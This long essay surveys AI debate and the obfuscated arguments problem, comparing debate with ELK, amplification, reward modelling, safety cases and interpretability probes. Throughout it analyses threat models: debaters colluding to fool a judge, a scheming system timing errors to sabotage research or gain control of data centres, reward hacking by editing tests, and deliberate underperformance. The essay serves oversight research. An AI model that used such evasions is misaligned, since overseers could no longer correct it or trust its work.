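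Suppose people give the correct label a probability of 95% on each of 200 husky photos, whether they use a snow guide or a wolf guide. Using natural logarithms, the photos add about −10.3 to both guides' scores, so they favor neither guide. If people find the wolf guide a thousand times more plausible than the snow guide, its total score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

People only have to look at one photo at a time, and models trained to imitate their judgements can do most of the scoring. People could also compare guides in pairs instead of putting a number on each guide's plausibility. But for a serious task, the guide has to contain everything that a large neural network could learn from the same data. Nobody could read such a guide, so people would need debate or a similar method to help them judge it and use it. The guide would also help debate because, as Barnes told Filan,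 a debate could then end either in a step of reasoning or in something in the guide that was learned from the data.

For Klingon, the guide would be a helper model that explains words and phrases. People would use its explanations to predict the next word of a Klingon text, and training would adjust the helper until they predicted well. They would then use the same helper to grade translations into English. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that this could fail, because the helper could get people to predict perfectly by giving them the next word, such as the Klingon for "pineapple", without explaining anything.

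Barnes described the general form of this failure to Filan. A guide that consists of the instruction "copy the output of this big neural network" will predict as well as the network does but teach people nothing. To rule it out, people would have to give a higher prior to guides that reveal more of the network's knowledge. Nobody knows how to write such guides for a subject like protein folding in a form that people can understand and computers can search efficiently. Barnes considered a guide made of a neural network and notes on what each part detects. People would then have to judge whether the notes are right, for example whether a part labeled a husky detector responds to ears and fur or only to snow.

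She called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and Christiano described his version for translation as a "vague hope". The method, proposed as a way to complete debate, may itself depend on a solution to ELK. In a comment on *Notes on learning the prior*, a later review of the idea, Irving mentioned "something like ELK works" as one possible solution to its difficulties, since developers could then restrict a model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

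### Assuming that debate works

Christiano and colleagues reach ELK differently, by asking how people could label the hard cases in the vault so that the reporter can be trained on them directly. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. One person stages a theft using flaw 9, while another watches the video, checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. The person who staged the theft can label the case correctly even though the watcher could not. But a reporter that simulates a watcher who checks all hundred flaws would also match those labels, and it would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

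Debate is one way to teach people such facts. Developers could use it to train AI assistants that do scientific research and explain the results. They could also use iterated amplification, in which a person hands parts of a hard question to AI assistants, and a new assistant learns to imitate the whole team. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these methods face many problems, citing the work on obfuscated arguments in a footnote. They argue that a gap remains even if the methods work as well as anyone could hope.

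The gap arises because gradient descent may pick up a regularity with far less computing power than any process of explaining that regularity to people would need. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, making a long series of small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. Training a model to predict how proteins fold could take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the explaining model took a hundred times as much, a developer with only enough computing power for the predictor could not bring human understanding up to the predictor's level. The reporter could then get a perfect score by imitating the best-informed people available, and still fail to report a theft that relied on something those people had not learned.

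Imitative generalization might close this gap, because it searches for the best guide to the data without waiting for people to discover it. Christiano and colleagues assume that it works too, but point out that the best guide may not include concepts like "diamond" and "room". If it describes the vault atom by atom, for instance, people could use it to predict every frame of the video without knowing how to work out from it whether the diamond is there.

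This argument would still hold if someone found a way to defeat obfuscated arguments. It concerns what could happen and includes no estimate of how often. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. They call it plausible that explaining takes more resources than predicting, but allow that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. They also want a reporter whose training adds only a little to the cost of the original model. A developer willing to pay a hundred times more could close the gap in the protein example. Whether people need all of a model's knowledge is a separate dispute.

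### Is the vault's secret obfuscated?

In January 2022, Alex Ray objected that debate ought to solve the vault example. He imagined adding two AI barristers, one arguing for people to approve a plan and the other for them to reject it. The barrister arguing for rejection has every reason to mention that someone will put a screen in front of the camera, because this fact is short and plain and would change anyone's mind. Ray knew that debate had trouble with obfuscated knowledge, but this knowledge did not look obfuscated. If the other barrister answered with an obfuscated argument, people could disbelieve any argument they couldn't follow.

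Someone who helped write the vault example replied that the evidence can be obfuscated even when the fact is simple. The predictor's internal model may work "just because", meaning that it fits the data and there is no further reason a person could follow. A debater who appeals to the model has to show both that it describes reality well and that it implies something about the diamond. Debate cannot really handle the first part. The debater also can't take people to look behind the screen, because the plan has only been proposed, not carried out.

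Ray reread the report and still thought that the knowledge in question was not obfuscated. The author replied that a person may need to see only a small fragment of an enormous computation to reach the right verdict. But there is no short proof that this is the right fragment, and other fragments would lead to a different verdict. ELK is about getting the model to report truthfully on whatever fragment a person asks about, instead of inventing one. Ray said he had missed this because he had pictured a system that generated the fragments itself.

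The reply refutes the claim that simple facts are always easy to debate. "RSA-2048 is not prime" is a short claim with a short proof, but "there will be a screen in front of the camera" may have no short proof. Ray's barristers would still be useful for many plans. If the trick relies on a flaw in the camera's software that an engineer could understand, the barrister arguing for rejection can explain it step by step. Ray's advice to disbelieve whatever is unclear would stop some bad plans, but it would also stop good plans whose safety rests on equally unclear evidence.

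### Would solving one problem solve the other?

The obfuscated arguments problem seems to reduce to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in the computer science sense that solving the second problem would also solve the first. Both debaters in an obfuscated debate know that the conclusion is wrong. If people had a reporter that answered honestly from a debater's knowledge, they could ask the reporter and learn that the conclusion was wrong, even though neither debater could find the flaw.

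To show that debate is stuck until someone solves ELK, a critic must also establish that nobody can deal with obfuscated arguments without solving it. The evidence for that is weaker. Barnes and Christiano left open the possibility of a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws. They also described a situation in which the honest debater's argument matches the debater's own concepts so well that the debater would notice any error, and the only difficulty is convincing the judge of this. If the debater could demonstrate this ability, the judge could settle the debate without taking the model's intuitions on trust.

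Better debate rules might help people judge long, fragile arguments but do nothing when a model has no argument that people could follow. A physicist's answer about floating ice has an argument that a layperson could follow, although it is long and a single bad step can ruin it. A model that learned Klingon from raw text may have no such argument. Barnes made this distinction in June 2025, in a comment on prover-estimator debate. She hoped for a protocol that could recognize when debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw, as they would in a proof that a primality test is correct. Such a protocol would let people trust more of the long, fragile arguments, but it "wouldn't get us to full ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge), because models might still know things for which they have no human-understandable argument. Her example was translation, which lacks a compact and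 stable argument, though she added that such cases might be relatively rare.

The boundary is not sharp. The Klingon texts are a kind of argument for what "qapla" means, and a debater with perfect recall and unlimited time might be able to present it. Training may also affect how much of its evidence a debater can still produce. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may throw away their reasoning because they have had little use for it afterwards, and that models rewarded for explaining themselves might keep more of theirs.

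## The case that debate need not reveal everything a model knows

Debaters may be unable to argue for some of what a model knows, but this counts against debate only if debate is supposed to extract everything the model knows. In January 2021, a month after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that they were expecting too much of debate.

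### What Ngo wanted from debate

People cannot pass on everything they know even when they are trying to help, because much of it is intuition built through practice. Ngo was not sure what it would mean to extract all of an agent's knowledge, when so much of it is tacit or vague. He thought a method that gave people reliable access to part of that knowledge would still be very useful.

Ngo argued that most of the value of a major scientific advance lies in its high-level concepts, which people could put into practice without a very capable AI supervising the work. He thought a trustworthy system that only answered questions could also research how to build safe agents, and help people predict and prevent those agents' misbehaviour. Avoiding an existential disaster requires reasoning that is reliable enough to detect catastrophes, and he expected that to be much easier than finding the truth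 about every subtle question. He also expected harmful actions to have consequences that people could check. For example, if a debater says that a code change contains a back door, the debater can give the password that opens it, and the judge can try it.

Barnes told Filan that knowing everything a model knows would be enough for safety, since people could ask it whether it was deceiving them and could use for their own ends any knowledge it might use to gain power. Whether they needed to know all of it was "a bit less clear". She hoped they did not, though she found it scary to think of a model having the advantage of knowing things they did not. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman argues that the more true beliefs people can reliably elicit from models, the less room a deceptive model has to convince them of something false.

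### One missing consequence

Critics answer that a single missing fact can be the one that matters. Barnes and Christiano meant something narrower by a model telling people everything it knows than the phrase suggests. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should tell people what those consequences are. A model could accurately describe ninety-nine consequences of a plan and leave out the hundredth, which is that the model gains control of the company's servers.

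Training can make this worse. Suppose debate exposes the harm in 99% of dangerous plans, and developers penalize the model for proposing those. A model searching for plans that score well would then choose dangerous plans only from the remaining 1%. Debate would catch none of the dangerous plans the model proposed, even though it would catch 99% of a random sample.

Barnes described to Filan how a debate should catch such a plan. One copy of the model proposes it, and another says the real reason for the proposal is that it would give the model a lot of power. If the second copy can support the accusation, people reject the plan. If it can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, they accept it. A true accusation therefore fails if it rests on an intuition or on a flaw the critic can't locate.

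This shows that partial access can fail where it matters most. Nobody has measured how often dangerous consequences are hard to demonstrate. Many would be easy to demonstrate, like the back door with its password. Ngo's argument is sound for those, but a model under pressure to get its plans approved has a reason to avoid them.

### Can people recognize a good argument?

A commenter on Ngo's essay disputed his assumption that human reasoning is reliable enough. The commenter argued that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved against human persuaders, and may fail against a system that searches much harder for persuasive arguments.

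The commenter explained why with simple statistics. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness is the sum of its real quality and the error in people's judgement of it. Both follow independent bell curves with an average of zero, but the error has ten times the variance of the quality. If a search turns up an argument with a persuasiveness of 11, on average 1 point of that is quality and 10 points are error. The argument is better than average but far worse than it looks. If people judge some subjects less reliably than others, a search for persuasive arguments will also tend to lead to those subjects.

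An opponent in a debate can reduce this error only by finding the flaw, so an obfuscated argument keeps its undeserved appeal.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted the comparison between debate and Go. He argued that people know the rules of Go and need help only with searching through the possible games. In an argument about morality, a debater can also exploit the judge's own weaknesses, so the main task would be correcting the judge. Rafael Harth suggested training debaters only on physics and mathematics, then eventually asking them for a provably safe way to build AI. Steiner replied that defining "safe" was a moral question. If somebody wrote down a definition, debaters could argue about whether a design met it, but he thought they might still win by tricks that people would consider cheating.

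Ngo was more interested in using debate to find training methods and research approaches than in checking one particular design. He expected that many such methods and approaches would produce safe systems. Debate can reveal less when it is used this way, because someone looking for any one of a hundred good methods can discard every proposal that the debaters fail to support and lose little. Discarding unsupported proposals doesn't help someone who has to decide whether one particular plan is safe.

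### Debate as a source of better rewards

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aimed for oversight as good as a person could provide if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for its output. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the company's researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton gave debate the narrower job of making the rewards used in training more accurate. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model scores the answers instead of a person.

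In this set-up, a model called Alice proposes a solution and a second model, Bob, attacks it. The judge, also a language model, reads the exchange and decides whether Alice was right, and the verdict becomes Alice's reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer and drop Bob and the rest of the debate.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as his attacks lead Alice to give correct first answers. People's role is to write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, not to judge individual answers.

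The purpose of debate here is to keep mistakes in supervision from teaching a model to misbehave. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that if training often rewards tricks such as editing the tests, a coding agent may develop a general tendency to act as though the ends justify the means. They consider preventing this the main reason to use debate, ahead of using it to train models on tasks designed specifically to teach honesty. Their experiments on competition mathematics gave some support to the idea that an opponent makes the reward harder to cheat.

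For this purpose, Alice does not need to explain everything she knows. She can choose a good way to organize a program using an intuition she could never defend, and still earn the right reward if the program works and Bob finds nothing wrong with it. An obfuscated argument causes harm when Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can't find the flaw, and the judge rewards her anyway. Each such case is a supervision mistake, and a developer might tolerate a few.

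But wrong answers with untraceable flaws may not stay rare. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents it. If these wrong answers earn high rewards, training will favour them, and they can become common.

Their approach also has to begin before a model becomes seriously misaligned. In theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win. Two copies of a model that already wanted to deceive people could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to start with models that do not collude and to train them so that collusion does not develop. Debate used this way may stop a model from learning to hide things, but it helps much less if the model is already hiding something.

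### When a few mistakes do little harm

Whether a developer can tolerate occasional mistakes depends on what the system is doing. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, if the system starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens. The definition excludes any system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

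According to Christiano, the total loss from using such a system, compared with one that always does what people want, should be at most a constant times ρ × k × √T. Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up with it, and T is the total number of decisions.

If ρ is $10, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the loss over a million decisions is at most $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps adapting to the cases it encounters. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for certain simple learning problems but usually not for neural networks. Christiano nevertheless expected networks to behave similarly.

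The formula assumes that the reward is perfect. This is a serious restriction, because Christiano thought that defining a good enough reward would probably require something like "knowing what the model knows". Single errors are tolerable when stakes are low, but people still have to be able to tell good behaviour from bad on average.

They also have to notice slow damage. Christiano warned that a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understood. He had elsewhere imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. Each decision might look harmless or even profitable, while the company's code became impossible to maintain and it lost its customers' goodwill.

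### A safety case built on low stakes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe how a developer might use debate in a low-stakes setting. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It typically spends about 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

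The claim at the top of their safety case is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. They concentrate on the danger that the research copy will sabotage the company's work, for example by faking results. The top claim rests on four others:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play the debate game about as well as they can, so that neither would gain much by playing differently.
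2. When both play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, called ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

To support the third claim, the company keeps holding debates about the system's answers and actions after training, and regularly retrains the system on the results. Even a model that behaved well in training only to avoid correction would face the same pressure during use. Another version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

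The fourth claim requires the developer to estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and then show that the system is very unlikely to take that many in one run. Since nobody knows which errors the judge will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that each missed error does as much harm as possible.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The developer cannot compare the system's answers with known correct ones, because people would hardly need debate if they had those. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide the end of every branch. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances.

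M would reject an obfuscated argument because it checks every branch. In a debate, the honest debater would probably miss the false branch and lose. Debate and M would then disagree, and the developer would lose the reason for believing the error rate is low. More training during use would not restore that reason, because the training relies on the same faulty verdicts.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest a version of Christiano's formula that allows for an imperfect reward. It adds a second loss proportional to ρ × ε′ × T, where ρ is the maximum harm per decision, ε′ is the error rate, and T is the number of decisions. With a 1% error rate and at most $10 of harm per decision, this loss comes to 10 cents per decision. Unlike the loss from slow adaptation, it does not shrink as the system makes more decisions. Every obfuscated argument that wins in training adds to ε′.

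They hoped that a protocol then in preparation, prover-estimator debate, would solve this problem for arguments that survive small errors in the probabilities assigned to their parts. For other questions, the protocol would return no answer, which would make the system less useful but would not produce a false answer. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect that some knowledge, such as a sense of which research plans are promising, can be learned only from many examples, and that debate would therefore cover fewer questions. In their safety case, these gaps mainly make the system less useful. This is close to the standard Ngo proposed.

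Other parts of the case are weak too. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, and no one yet knows how to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind.

### A 1% error rate in two uses

Suppose a developer has somehow shown that a system is wrong 1% of the time. The developer gives it 1,000 small research tasks, such as choosing a rule for what a program should keep in memory. About ten answers will be wrong. If each wastes two days before someone notices, the developer loses about twenty days of work, which is far less than it gains if the other 990 answers each save a week.

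The harm from occasional errors stays small only if they cannot combine into something worse. Suppose a research run involves 200 actions and sabotaging it would take ten bad ones. At a 1% error rate, the system averages two bad actions per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 25,000.

A scheming system would choose when to make its errors. Over 100 such runs it takes 20,000 actions, so a 1% error rate allows it 200 bad ones. It could behave perfectly in most runs and make ten errors in an important one. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. For the same reason, Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make it harder for the system to coordinate across runs, though they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate anyway.

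Now suppose the company asks the same system whether to give it permanent control of all the company's data centres. If the system has a 1% chance of being wrong, the company has a 1% chance of a loss that nobody can repair, and it may not be able to retrain the system afterwards.

The real risk could be much higher, because the 1% is an average. If the system answers the 1,000 research questions correctly and lies only about the data centres, its overall error rate is about 0.1%, well within the developer's standard.

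Holding more debates about the irreversible decision would help if their errors were independent. Three debates that were each wrong 1% of the time would then all be wrong only once in a million. But the same critic can repeatedly fail to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If one of 1,024 branches contains a false statement and the critic can only guess which, a hundred debates would have only about a 9% chance of finding it.

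Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable standard for small tasks whose results people can correct, and debate can meet it without revealing everything a model knows. Before an irreversible action, people need to learn of any consequence that would change their decision, but they still don't need the rest of the model's knowledge, which has no bearing on that decision. If debate cannot give them enough assurance about those consequences, they can refuse the action, divide it into steps they can undo, or rely on another safeguard.

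Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems used in low-stakes settings could do much of the research needed to make later, high-stakes ones safe. One critic of debate research doubts that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would speed up the most important safety research more than tenfold. The critic also fears that a partly successful method would lead developers to trust it where it fails. A defender of debate replied that the same objection would apply to most safety work in other fields, such as seat belts in cars. The critic answered that seat belts did not have to work the first time because engineers could learn from crashes, whereas a single failure of a very capable AI might leave no such chance.

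## Whether every oversight method shares the problem

A developer who gives up on debate still has to supervise the AI system some other way. If the alternatives miss the same flaws, obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight in general and give little reason to abandon debate. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

### One bad code change under five methods

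Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the everyday example of an obfuscated code change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant Python function. It is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either. Suppose an AI system submits such a change to a company's billing software, with one serious bug that the existing tests miss. The system has seen enough code to suspect that something is wrong, but neither it nor any of the company's other models can find the bug.

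In plain human rating, a person reads the change and scores it. Training rewards the system for high scores, usually through a reward model trained to predict people's scores. The person here sees code that looks reasonable and gives it a good score. People miss many bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, typically spent about fifty minutes reviewing each piece, but they caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than AI models did.

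With AI-written critiques, a second model lists the faults it finds, and the rater reads the list alongside the code. Training rewards the critic when raters find its critiques useful, and rewards the coding system according to the rater's final score. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they had model-written critiques. It also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what the flaw was. The gap did not clearly shrink in larger models, which suggests that they detect some flaws they do not describe.

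The billing bug is an extreme case of that gap. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted and explained, so somebody always knew the right answer, and the critic got no practice with bugs that nobody can find. It could still warn that the function is too tangled to trust. But a rater who acts on such warnings will also reject tangled code that works. Critics also sometimes invent bugs, so raters have reason to discount a complaint that doesn't identify a specific one.

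*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which trains an AI model to give the answer that a person reaches by splitting a hard question among copies of the model. The improved model assists the person in the next round, and if all goes well it ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. For the billing change, the person might ask the copies whether each of a thousand pieces works. If no copy finds anything wrong, the person concludes that the change is sound. The model learns to give the same answer even if it has information suggesting a flaw, because training rewards it only for matching the team.

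*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which trains a series of AI agents, each of which helps a person judge the work of the next. A reward model learns from the person's assisted judgements, and the new agent learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly. One helper might summarize the billing change while another looks for security holes. Leike and colleagues warn that these checks have to cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest having one agent propose the list of checks and another point out what is missing. That helps when someone forgot a check, but not when every helper carries out the check and misses the bug.

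In debate, the judge follows the branch that the critic disputes and rewards whichever side wins. The critic has to guess where the flaw is and usually guesses wrong.

| Method | What the supervisor sees | What training rewards | Does it catch the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain human rating | The code | A high score from the rater | No |
| AI-written critiques | The code and a list of suspected faults | A high score from the rater; for the critic, useful critiques | Only if the rater acts on a vague warning |
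| Iterated amplification | Pieces of the code and the assistants' answers | Matching the team's answer | No |
| Recursive reward modelling | The code and the helpers' reports | A high score from the assisted rater | No |
| Debate | The disputed branch | Winning the debate | Only if the critic guesses the right branch |

Running the code could improve every oversight method. If the bug spoils one invoice in ten, a week of trial use will show that the change is bad, even though nobody can say why. Leike and colleagues mention real-world results as a possible source of feedback. Such feedback is less useful for a bug that appears once in three years, or for a decision whose consequences arrive too late to correct.

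### The case that the problem is shared

Barnes described the amplification version of the problem in a reply to a reader. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. People can't always tell whether a split leads to a right or wrong answer unless they unpack the entire tree of questions.

The number RSA-2048 shows how this can happen without a dishonest debater. Suppose a person divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and asks a copy of the model whether each range contains a factor. No copy can find one, so if every copy gives its best guess, the person gets a thousand noes and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

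The copies could instead report a one-in-a-thousand chance of a factor in each range, and the person could add up the doubts. But a sound argument of a thousand steps, each of which the copies consider 99.9% certain, would give the same total. The person, like the debate judge, must therefore either accept some bad arguments or reject some good ones.

Barnes planned a longer post on this, but a reader who later looked for it found nothing, so the amplification version remains a sketch. If it is right, it also applies to recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues describe as a form of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

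A lone rater doesn't have to work through a tree of arguments, but does no better than a debate judge. Researchers have tested a similar setup called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' errors with human consultants came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

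Forcing a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong may make consultancy look worse than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let each model argue for its own view. On programming problems and grid puzzles, they compared a judge who heard only the model that proposed the answer with one who also heard a critic. For three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts and reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

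The improvement also depended on the judge checking what the critic said. If the critic can say only that the billing change has a bug somewhere, the judge has nothing to check, and debate should do about as well as a rater without a critic. That would be a disappointing result for debate, but it wouldn't be a reason to go back to using a rater alone.

### Two ways a shortcut can fail

Irving, in a comment on prover-estimator debate, described debate and amplification as ways to speed up the evaluation of a large computation, like the procedure M in the safety case, which checks every branch of an argument. The safety of debate then depends on two questions:

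1. Is the slow computation safe, even if something disturbs it slightly?
2. Does training for debate produce the slow computation's result, or something close to it?

Obfuscated arguments are a training problem, because a debate can miss a bad branch that the slow computation would check. Amplification has the same problem if the copies of the model guess at subquestions that a full tree of people would have worked through. Theorists have mostly studied which answers a judge could certify, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning instead.

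Plain human rating hardly uses a shortcut. The computation is one person reading the code, and a reward model may predict that person's score very well. But the person misses the bug, so even successful training reproduces an inadequate judgement.

Systematic human error can make even the slow computation unsafe. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Following every branch to its end wouldn't help, because the same bias would affect the answers there. Irving agreed that this could defeat the method before training became relevant. He was especially worried about plans to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

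*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore replace people's answers to any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. The defender should win only if its argument would hold whichever answers the critic replaced.

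If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, the critic can replace 100 answers. An argument that needs every step fails if the critic replaces one, so the remedy excludes the fragile arguments that are vulnerable to obfuscation. It can also exclude sturdier ones. In the earlier example of a claim that needs a majority of 99 papers, even the support of 66 is not enough, because the critic can replace 17 of those answers and leave only 49. A commenter raised a more general form of this objection, that the critic could use all its replacements on the few answers that matter to the question at hand.

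The meaning of ε also depends on which questions people are answering. Someone who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. Developers also cannot measure the error rate directly on questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply was that larger teams of experts could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until it began to interfere with useful work, then lower it slightly. That would set ε by how much interference developers will tolerate, with no guarantee that it is high enough to be safe.

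### The case that debate is worse

Debate rewards a model for defending a wrong answer if it wins. To obfuscate an argument in the way Barnes and Christiano describe, someone must choose subclaims that sound honest but that nobody can decide, and a debater on the wrong side has an incentive to look for them. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, and training rewards it only for answering that subquestion well. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, imitative amplification, in which the model only learns to imitate a person who has access to the model, so training doesn't reward it for persuading that person.

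Barnes made a similar comparison when she spoke to Filan about arguments that are convincing but wrong. If such arguments are a problem, she said, "debate will have it and IDA [iterated amplification] might have it". She thought developers were more likely to avoid the problem by luck with amplification than with debate.

This is a real advantage, but it comes from imitation rather than from amplification itself. Christiano and colleagues expected that for many important uses, developers would turn the team's answers into a reward and train the model to maximize it. The model would then learn to produce whatever the team approves of, as it does in recursive reward modelling and plain human rating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training for approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A model can therefore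 learn to produce code with undetectable bugs even if it is never trained against an opponent.

Under imitation, nobody gains from persuading the supervisor or from exposing a mistake, so the team may overlook a bug that a motivated critic would have found. Debate is better than imitation at handling bugs that a critic can point to, but worse when the bugs are ones that only a search for undetectable errors would produce. Which kind is more common depends on how training changes the debaters.

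Debate may also look worse than it is because researchers have tested it more than the other methods. Barnes told Filan that trying out a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, because none of them is allowed to know the whole context, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet evaluated amplification or recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. It worked well, but a fixed program, rather than a person, split the problems into subquestions, so the experiments could not show whether people would choose subquestions the model can't answer.

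*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength. But oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system was 400 Elo points stronger, a gap that would normally let the stronger side win about ten games in eleven. None of the four games tested amplification.

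Critics can also say that debate has lost more than other methods because its proponents claimed more for it. That is fair compared with human rating or written critiques, which never offered a way to verify an exponentially long argument, but less fair compared with the other recursive methods, whose proponents also made large claims. Amplification was supposed to approximate an exponentially large team. Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modelling to logical statements of the form "there is a proposal such that, for every objection, ...", where each added agent adds a layer. They noted that almost any formal statement mathematicians care about has this form, and concluded that the method might cover a very general range of tasks.

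Debate has disappointed more, but that doesn't make it the worse choice now. Researchers have also done more work on fixing it, including protocols meant to deny a dishonest debater its reward even when nobody can find the flaw in its argument.

### Reading the model instead of its answer

Methods that read a model's internal computation don't need anyone to find the bug. The system that wrote the billing change internally represents it as possibly flawed, and detecting that representation would give the company enough reason to reject the change or ask for a simpler one.

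*Caught in the Act* (2025) gives some grounds for hope. It describes linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. At best, they distinguished deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions with more than 90% accuracy. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time about honest and deceptive arguments alike, and 100 out of 10,000 code changes come with a deceptive defence. The probe would flag 90 of those 100, along with 990 of the 9,900 changes defended honestly, so eleven out of twelve flags would be false. A company could still ask for simpler versions of all 1,080 flagged changes, but the other ten changes with deceptive defences would get through.

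Researchers can check the probe against known answers on factual questions. They have no such answers for the billing change, so they need another reason to believe the probe tracks what the model knows rather than what a person would think. Reading internals therefore shifts the difficulty to this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will convince people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour, for example if the malign reasoning it reveals also predicts what the model does. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls current techniques unreliable but acknowledges that future research, perhaps done by large numbers of AI systems, could change this.

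Moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile. A probe may fail because it has learned the wrong pattern, while a debate fails because the critic searches the wrong part of the argument. If these failures are unrelated, the probe will flag some of the obfuscated arguments that fool the judge. The methods can also be combined. Leike and colleagues, for example, listed interpreting a new agent's internals as one way a helper could assist the person judging that agent.

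### What "shared" covers

People who say that every method has this problem may mean only methods that split questions into parts. The arguments support that narrower claim, though for amplification and recursive reward modelling they are theoretical. UK AISI describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For methods that split questions, this reduction fails when the model cannot answer one of the parts and the people combining the parts cannot tell.

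Every method that judges outputs shares the problem in the sense that no judge can point to a flaw that nobody can find. But this does not show that the methods are equally bad. They differ in how strongly training pushes a model to produce such flaws, whether the model gets its reward when a flaw goes unfound, and how much the supervisor learns from running the code.

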